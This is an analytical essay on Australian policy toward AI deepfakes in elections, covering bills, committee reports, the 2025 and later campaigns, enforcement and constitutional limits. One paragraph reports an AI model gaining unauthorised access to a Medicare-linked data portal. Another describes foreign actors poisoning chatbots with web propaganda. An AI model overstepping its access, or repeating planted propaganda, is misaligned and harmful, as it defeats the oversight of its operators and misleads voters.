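The House passed the misinformation bill on 7 November 2024, with 23 government amendments. It reached the Senate on 18 November, and the Senate removed it from its list of business a week later. A statement published by Comms Room defended the bill, accused the Coalition of putting partisanship above the public interest, and acknowledged that the government lacked support in the Senate.

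The guardrails were not dropped until later. Public consultation on them closed on 4 October 2024, according to SBS's *Why you could see deepfake ads*, six days before the interim report came out. The Senate committee's final report went further and called for a dedicated law on high-risk AI across the whole economy. The law would cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, iTnews reported in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

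In its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government chose instead to rely mainly on existing laws and adapt them where necessary. It also committed $29.8 million over four years to an AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and advises ministers and regulators but is not a regulator. The April 2026 response lists the fourth recommendation, on applying the guardrails to elections, in two places but does not mention the guardrails in either.

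This reliance on existing law is awkward for elections. The response lists privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workplace and discrimination law, among others, as the foundation for dealing with AI harms. It does not list electoral law, although the Senate committee had heard extensive evidence of gaps in that law.

Binding rules for AI companies came back under discussion in late 2026, for reasons unconnected with elections. In September OpenAI reported that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Parliament had set up in August, responded with early advice to the prime minister. It recommended that independent experts inside leading AI companies report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry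 calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

On 10 November Anthony Albanese announced a law and a new regulator for companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced kind. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists three duties:

1. The companies must let independent evaluators examine their models.
2. They must keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment.
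3. They must notify the government quickly of incidents.

Like the old guardrails, these duties are mandatory, but they apply to the companies that build the models, while the fourth recommendation was about AI in electoral or political settings. A party could make a fake of the prime minister with a model whose developer had met all three duties. Unless the government adds provisions on political uses when it drafts the law, the new regulator will have no obvious role in a campaign.

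### Teaching voters to recognise fakes

Improving AI literacy was the one recommendation that all six senators could more or less accept, and it had no deadline. It is also the one on which the government can point to some activity before the 2025 election. The Australian Electoral Commission expanded its Stop and Consider campaign, with digital and social media advertisements that sent voters to a page on its website with tips on detecting false or misleading information about the electoral process. It spread the same advice through community education and public relations.

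Like the AEC's powers, the campaign was limited to the electoral process, so it was better suited to a fake instruction on how to fill in a ballot paper than to a fake tax announcement. Some of the habits it encouraged may have been useful for both. The government's response gives no figures on how many people saw the material or whether it made them better at recognising fakes.

The majority had specifically mentioned government agencies and parliamentarians. In July 2025 the government launched GovAI, a service that lets public servants develop AI skills safely, and that November it published an AI plan for the public service. It also offered a million fully subsidised places on a short online course about adopting AI. These measures are mostly training in how to use AI at work, a different skill from judging whether a political video is real. The government's response describes no measures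 for parliamentarians.

The most relevant measure is a National Media Literacy Strategy, meant to help Australians build the skills they need online. In April 2026 the government still described it as a commitment and gave no date. That November, the Joint Select Committee called for a national approach to AI literacy in its final report, according to *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* in Dynamic Business. The Senate committee had recommended much the same thing two years earlier.

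### The response of April 2026

The government replied to the interim report almost 18 months later, 11 months after the election that most concerned the committee. The response is divided by theme into seven parts, each headed by a list of the recommendations it "addresses", but it does not state whether the government accepts or rejects any of the interim report's five recommendations. The government has explicitly accepted recommendations from other inquiries. In the part about automated decisions, it recorded that it had accepted two recommendations of a royal commission, and in November 2026 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of AI cyber breaches on the day it released them.

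The part on elections is headed "Government is expanding digital literacy to safeguard Australian elections", which fairly describes its contents. It covers all five interim recommendations in six short paragraphs. One describes the purpose of the Electoral Communications Bill and says that the government introduced it in 2024, but omits that it lapsed without a vote, so a reader who did not know the history could easily think it was still before Parliament. Another cites a reassuring assessment of the 2025 election by the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that advises the AEC on threats to elections.

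The response's only statement about future law is that the government "will consider any changes to electoral laws following the JSCEM inquiry". This looks more like postponement than preparation, because the government had already developed a bill on the subject, with a panel, exceptions and penalties, in response to an earlier inquiry by the same committee. The response also does not say whether the government still supports that bill. There is still a reasonable case for waiting. JSCEM has members from several parties, and Sheldon had wanted support from across politics before Parliament restricted political speech. The committee could also compare the forecasts of 2024 with what had happened.

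### What JSCEM and the other committees have done since

The Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters began its review on 3 September 2025 and took submissions until 28 February 2026, according to its *Inquiry into the 2025 federal election*. By 1 July 2026 it had released an interim report with 14 recommendations, which The Southern Wire summarised in *Electoral committee warns of 'assault on democracy'* (2026). The "assault" in the headline referred mainly to the conduct of campaigners at polling places. The committee recommended a mandatory code of conduct for candidates and campaign workers there, compulsory registration of campaigners, and stronger powers for the AEC to remove people who behave aggressively.

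JSCEM said it needed to do more work on generative AI in electoral material, and it planned a final report for November 2026. One of its interim recommendations, for tougher authorisation laws so that voters can see clearly who pays for electoral advertising, relates indirectly to deepfakes. It would make campaigners easier to trace, but would not change whether a properly authorised deepfake is lawful.

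The timetable is fairly tight again. A final report in November 2026 leaves one to two years before the next election is due. The 2024 bill allowed more than a year between its introduction and the start of its main ban. If the government needs as long to put a similar ban in place for an election in the first half of 2028, it will have to introduce a new bill by about early 2027.

Parliament has been considering the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026, which would make online services responsible for preventing certain harms to their users. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill's main provisions, including risk assessments, protections for children, and notices ordering the removal of fake nude images, cyberbullying and abuse of adults. The notices could help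 a candidate targeted by a pornographic deepfake, one of the harms witnesses described in 2024.

The bill may not cover a fake policy announcement. None of the provisions described in the committee's headings is specific to elections, and a lie about tax, for example, has little in common with the abuse they name. Coverage would depend on how broadly regulators and courts read the bill's category of "seriously harmful material", and it would be unwise to count on a broad reading.

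The Joint Select Committee's final report of November 2026 contains more than 40 recommendations, none of them yet law, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee thought people should have more control over the use of their image, voice and likeness in AI-generated content. If Parliament made that a legal right, a politician could object to a deepfake because they hadn't consented to it. A court might then have less need to decide whether a political claim was true, but it would still have to decide how to treat satire, and the politician would still have to find out who made the video.

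## What the 2025 election and later campaigns show

The 2025 election went smoothly without new rules on deepfakes, which supports the Coalition's view that AI was not yet an imminent danger. But the official assurances cover less than they seem to, and later campaigns have produced material that neither a ban on faking politicians nor a code for technology companies would address.

### The size of the threat

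The committee had delayed its final report because of the American election of 5 November 2024. Six days after the vote, Sheldon thought AI had had little effect on the result, but that disinformation had clouded the race and platforms should be accountable for it (Muscat, 2024, *Parliamentary inquiry chair says digital platforms need to be accountable for disinformation*). The final report took much the same view of AI two weeks later. That was too soon for anyone to have studied how particular fakes affected voters, so the finding is an early impression that nothing dramatic had happened.

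Plenty of deceptive AI content circulated in that campaign. The media researchers Angus and Andrejevic cite an investigation by ProPublica and the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that deceptive political ads had thrived on Facebook and Instagram. The ads often used AI-generated content, including fabricated audio of political figures, and one network of accounts had run about 100,000 misleading ads. Part of the aim was to collect people's personal information, which the ads could do without changing any votes.

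The official assessment of the Australian election rests on one sentence of advice from the board of the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce (EIAT). On 1 July 2025 the board told Jeff Pope, then acting Electoral Commissioner, that its agencies had identified no interference, foreign or otherwise, "that compromised the delivery of the 2025 federal election and would undermine" confidence in the results. Pope welcomed the advice in the Australian Electoral Commission's *Taskforce provides assurance on the 2025 federal election* (2025), but expected future elections to bring further challenges.

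That finding does not mention AI. It is mainly about the delivery of the election, and a fake tax announcement does not stop anyone from voting or officials from counting votes. The taskforce's monitoring also concentrates on false information about the electoral process, not on statements attributed to politicians. The finding's wording seems to be standard, since the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce's *EIAT Board advice to the Electoral Commissioner on the 2026 Farrer by-election* (2026) repeats it almost word for word.

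The Australian Electoral Commission's *2025 federal election report* (2025) attributes to the taskforce the more specific finding that AI did not interfere with the delivery of the election and was unlikely to have affected Australians' trust in the results. The AEC does not explain how the taskforce assessed trust. Neither this finding nor the taskforce's own statement rules out deceptive AI content in the campaign. The AEC saw people using generative AI for political messages and advertising, but it gives no count.

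Maley concludes that no false claim had a decisive or even substantial effect on the overall result. This is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement, but unlike the taskforce's sentence, it is about the outcome. He also cites a survey that Andrea Carson and Max Grömping ran in March and April 2025, in which at least two-thirds of more than 7,000 respondents said they had already come across false or misleading election information. The figure isn't specific to AI, and some respondents may have counted any claim they disagreed with.

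The AEC's public register of disinformation about the electoral process had nine entries for 2025. One concerned a video with a false caption saying it showed an AEC official rubbing out pencilled votes. The footage was real, but it came from the 2023 New South Wales state election, which the AEC did not run, and the official was filling in paperwork. The register does not show how many political deepfakes there were, because the AEC does not list false claims about policies or candidates.

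Some of the parties' own AI material was unlikely to be mistaken for anything real. The Nightly's *AI-generated aliens and TikTok trends* describes AI-generated extraterrestrials delivering messages in the major parties' advertising. Labor won 94 of the 150 seats in the House of Representatives, but its review of the victory still called for more work against AI disinformation, according to de Silva in *AI disinformation*. Because Labor had won so easily, it had no need to blame AI for anything, so its warning deserves some weight as a forecast, though it is not evidence that AI caused harm in 2025.

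Better evidence of deception comes from a year later. Atkinson (2026), in *AI errors reveal fake 'vox pop' interviews*, examined AI-generated videos in which Australians appeared to give their views on politics. In one, a reporter seemed to be stopping people in the street, and an interviewee praised the prime minister. The Facebook page behind the videos had deceived many Australian users. A ban on deepfakes of candidates would not have covered the videos, because they faked public opinion instead of impersonating a politician. They also appeared in April 2026, when no federal election was near, so a ban that began with the issue of the writs would not have applied either.

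The title of AAP's *Poisoned chatbots foreign actors could taint election* refers to another worry. Chatbots learn from text on the web, and many also search it before they answer, so someone who publishes enough propaganda may get a chatbot to repeat it to a voter who asks an innocent question. Platforms would have no single fake to remove, and an "AI-generated" label would add nothing because the voter already knows the answer came from a chatbot.

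AAP also reported concern about the "offseason" between elections, when foreign actors try to sow discord before stepping up their efforts in the campaign. The example was Romania's 2024 election, which the country had to hold again after a Russian influence campaign that used deepfakes. Romania is a serious counterexample to the calm American and Australian results. But the deepfakes were one part of a larger operation, and we can't infer from the decision to hold a new vote how many people they persuaded.

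On the available evidence, the Coalition was right about 2025. The majority had forecast attempts at disinformation without predicting that they would succeed, and the published assessments do not count attempts.

### What the voluntary commitments achieved

The Tech Accord, the companies' main promise on election deepfakes, covered elections in 2024. In late 2024 the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) therefore wrote to eight signatories (X, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Adobe) asking whether their commitments extended to Australia's 2025 election. According to the AEC, seven replied that they were still committed and explained how their work would apply. It did not name the company that failed to answer.

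Seven of the eight companies replied, which is a decent result for a letter with no legal force. But the replies were the companies' own accounts of their work and are not evidence of how many fakes they found or removed. The AEC could not compel the eighth company to respond, which is the weakness Reset.Tech had described to the Senate committee.

Companies can also change their policies. Meta used to give grants to three organisations that checked facts in Australia: AAP, RMIT University and Agence France-Presse. Maley notes that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has since expressed concern about "censorship" and begun to withdraw money from fact-checking, starting in the United States.

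Someone used AI to alter an image of Jacinta Allan, then Victoria's premier, so that she appeared to give a press conference in front of eight flags representing LGBTQI and pro-Palestinian causes. AAP FactCheck's *Victorian Premier targeted with false flag disinformation* points out that the flags are absent from genuine photographs and that the fake carries the watermark of a popular AI tool. The watermark helped a fact-checker, but it did not stop a Facebook user from sharing the picture as though it were real, with a comment about how "woke" it was.

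By 2026 the parties were using AI much more pointedly. The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026) collects examples, but the selection is not neutral because The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, which campaigns for truth in political advertising laws.

In the Victorian campaign, the Liberals ran deepfake advertisements based on rumours that the Labor premier, Ben Carroll, sometimes napped during the working day. Labor put the Liberal leader, Jess Wilson, and One Nation's Warren Pickering in a Halloween-themed advertisement about the "Americanisation" of health care. One Nation launched its campaign with an AI-generated video that a critic called a "collection of racist tropes".

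In Tasmania, the Liberal minister Eric Abetz published an AI-generated clip of a sad child who had practised the part of a shepherd in a nativity play that the school then cancelled. The clip promoted a claim by the premier, Jeremy Rockliff, that a public school was removing all references to Christmas from its end-of-year celebrations. The Point calls that claim erroneous. When critics objected that the scene was contrived, Abetz posted a deepfake of himself playing basketball.

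A label would be more useful in some of these cases than in others. Few viewers would take a Halloween scene for news footage, so labelling it would add little. A label on a realistic clip of Carroll asleep would help more, because people might otherwise take the clip as proof of the rumour. In the Tasmanian case, the important falsehood was the claim that the school had abolished Christmas, which viewers could believe even if they knew the child was artificial.

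The interim report's proposed codes on marking AI content were aimed at the wrong group for this kind of material, since the people using AI in these examples were politicians and established parties. They are publicly known and have reputations to lose, which makes them better candidates for a voluntary code than anonymous trolls. Rogers's idea of a code of conduct for them looks like a missed opportunity, though it might still have failed, because a party has little reason to give up a cheap and effective kind of advertisement unless its rivals do the same.

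### Who could enforce a rule

The AEC can handle a lot of complaints when its staff only have to decide whether a message carries the required authorisation details, not whether it is true. Between 2 February and 3 May 2025, it considered 2,910 complaints about electoral communications, reviewed 7,418 communications for correct authorisation and found 1,677 breaches. That was more breaches than at either of the previous two federal elections, but a lower share of the communications checked.

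Even a correct authorisation can fail to tell voters who is behind an advertisement. The ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, monitored the advertisements that study participants saw during the campaign. It found that an authorisation typically gives only the name and address of an intermediary. Its main example was Australians for Natural Gas, which presented itself as a grassroots group. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation had found that the group was working with Freshwater Strategy, the Coalition's pollster.

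Pope, by then confirmed as Electoral Commissioner, explained the limits of his powers to a parliamentary committee on AI on 14 October 2026. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House, asked about deepfakes of the prime minister handing "a bag of cash to someone dodgy" and biting the head off a puppy. According to The Queenslander, Pope answered that the AEC had no power to contain either. It could stop misleading content only if it concerned the casting of a vote.

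For nearly 90 years the Electoral Act prohibited false and defamatory statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, a rule that might have covered the bag of cash. Maley records that Parliament repealed it in 2007 on the advice of its electoral committee.

Pope was more open to a labelling duty than to having the AEC decide what is true, which he said it could do only very rarely. He warned that the more judgments it had to make, the greater the risk "around that impartiality being challenged". He had already told a hearing on the 2025 election that voters were the best regulators of campaign material, according to AAP's *Let voters be the judge on election lies*. Rogers had taken nearly the same position two years earlier, so this looks like the AEC's settled view.

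A labelling duty suits that view because it would give voters information and leave the judgment to them. It would be harder to enforce than authorisation, because officials would have to prove that an unlabelled video was AI-generated, whereas anyone can see that an address is missing. Education is the other tool Pope mentioned. The AEC's online videos on false information drew about 60,000 views in 2025, when the electoral roll had 18.1 million names, although its paid advertising presumably reached many more people.

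Two Australian jurisdictions have electoral officials handle complaints about misleading electoral advertisements, a job the AEC does not want. In South Australia, it is an offence to publish an electoral advertisement that presents a materially inaccurate and misleading claim as fact. The state's Electoral Commissioner considers complaints and can ask the advertiser to withdraw the material and publish a retraction. The courts deal with prosecutions and binding orders. The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which includes Canberra, has a similar offence, and its electoral commission handles complaints.

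South Australia's truth in political advertising law has operated for 40 years, which Bill Browne of the Australia Institute treats as proof that such laws are viable (*Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?*, The New Daily, 2026). This record is good evidence that an electoral commission can survive administering such a law. It is weaker evidence about AI, since nearly all of those years came before cheap deepfakes, and a federal commissioner would face more advertisements and more powerful complainants.

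During the ACT's 2024 election campaign, the Canberra Liberals released an entirely AI-generated advertisement with a deepfake of the Labor chief minister, Andrew Barr, even though the territory already had its truth law. Such a law prohibits false statements of fact, whatever technology the advertiser uses, so a deepfake that only mocks an opponent can be lawful.

In 2023 the federal electoral committee recommended a similar law, to be administered by a separate division inside the AEC. The government's 2024 bill, which lapsed, gave that role to a panel instead, and Maley doubts that this would have protected neutrality. Most of the panel's members would have been appointed on the minister's recommendation, and the bill did not exclude people with partisan backgrounds.

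He also thinks the deadlines were absurd. The usual limit was two days, or 24 hours for complaints made on polling day or on the Thursday or Friday before it. A deepfake of a public announcement might be disproved in that time, because the politician's office can quickly establish that the event never happened. A fake recording of a private conversation, like the one in Slovakia, would take longer to disprove. And 56% of Australians who voted in 2025 did so before election day, so even a fast ruling at the end of a campaign would come too late for them.

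New South Wales has no truth in political advertising law ahead of its March 2027 election. A petition with 31,537 signatures led to a debate in the state parliament in November 2026, but neither the Labor government nor the Coalition opposition committed to legislation, according to The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026). The proposed law could have prohibited falsely suggesting that a party will introduce a new tax, as the imaginary fake of the prime minister does.

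In the debate, Labor minister Jenny Aitchison pointed to separate legislation from earlier in 2026 that bans certain AI-generated political material. She also cited a 2024 parliamentary report on the practical difficulties of a truth law. New South Wales has therefore focused on the technology rather than on false claims, which South Australia's older law targets. This approach spares officials many arguments about policy claims, but it may force a party to drop a fake video about a new tax while leaving it free to print the same lie on a leaflet.

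### Whether a ban would survive in the High Court

The High Court recognised the implied freedom of political communication in 1992, when it struck down a federal ban on political advertising on radio and television during election periods. It set out the basis of the current test in *Lange v Australian Broadcasting Corporation* in 1997 and developed it in *McCloy v New South Wales* in 2015. If a law burdens political communication, the court asks two further questions:

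1. Is the law's purpose legitimate, meaning compatible with Australia's system of representative government?
2. Is the law a proportionate way of achieving that purpose? It must be suitable, in that it has a rational connection to the purpose. It must be necessary, in that no obvious alternative would work as well with less restriction. And its benefits must be adequate to justify the burden on speech.

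Any rule about political deepfakes would burden political communication, and protecting voters from fabricated statements attributed to candidates is very likely a legitimate purpose. The outcome of a court challenge would therefore depend on whether the rule was proportionate to that purpose.

The closest Australian precedent is *Cameron v Becker* (1995), in which the Supreme Court of South Australia upheld the state's truth in advertising law against a challenge based on the implied freedom. The decision offers limited support for a federal law. It does not bind the High Court, it predates *Lange* and *McCloy*, and it concerned false statements of fact rather than a whole category of technology.

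A full ban on AI-generated election material, like the one Pocock proposed, would be the hardest to defend. It would even cover videos a politician had made of himself, such as Abetz's basketball clip. A challenger could easily point to less restrictive alternatives, including labels and a ban limited to deceptive material. Limiting the ban to one election would reduce the burden but would not answer that objection. Pope told the October hearing that banning deepfakes entirely might breach the implied freedom.

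A labelling duty has much better prospects because campaigners could still publish what they liked. In *LibertyWorks v Commonwealth* (2021), a majority of the High Court upheld a duty to register certain political activities carried out for foreign principals, so the Constitution allows some compulsory disclosure. But a definition as loose as the lapsed bill's "digital technology" could burden a lot of ordinary campaigning for little benefit.

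A ban with exemptions falls between the two. If Parliament limited the ban to realistic fakes that present invented words or acts as real, and exempted satire and news reporting, it would resemble the law in *Cameron v Becker*. The government would still have to explain why labels were not enough. The altered picture of Allan would help its case, because someone passed the image off as genuine despite a visible sign of AI. But one picture is weak justification for creating a criminal offence or imposing a large fine.

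The smooth 2025 election could also make a law that restricts speech harder to defend in the High Court. The court does not require Parliament to wait until harm has occurred, and a government could rely on the fake street interviews, the Romanian case and the falling cost of making deepfakes. But the more speech a law restricts, the stronger its justification must be, and the government's own response cites the taskforce's assurance that nothing compromised the last election.
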